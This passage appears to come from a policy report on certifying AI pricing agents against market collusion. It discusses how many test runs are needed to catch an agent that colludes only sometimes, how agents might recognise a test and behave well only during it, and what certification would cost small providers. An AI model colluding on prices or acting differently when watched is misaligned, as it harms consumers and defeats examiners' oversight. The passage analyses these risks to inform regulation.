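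Tests can be inexpensive to run. Garra's full set of experiments cost about $100 in model fees, though designing realistic markets and replacing the tests regularly would cost much more. A single clean result wouldn't be enough, because agents may collude in only some runs. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), collusion appeared in one of five runs with ordinary prompts, none with added strategic guidance, and three when the agents had a persona that pursued long-term benefits. An agent that colludes in a fifth of its runs would pass five tests in a row about a third of the time, and an examiner would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it collude.

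An agent might also recognise the test and behave well only during it. The researchers compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which reduced their emissions when they detected an inspection. They suggest examining the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, but a provider that rents a closed model can't give an examiner that access.

The rule that voids a certificate when the prompt changes would heavily burden small providers, which may rewrite their prompts every week. Requiring certification for every agent that sells data for a few cents would probably keep more competitors out of the market than it would discipline. The case for mandatory certification is stronger for large sellers and for companies that supply pricing agents to many competing firms, where one badly designed agent could raise prices across a market.
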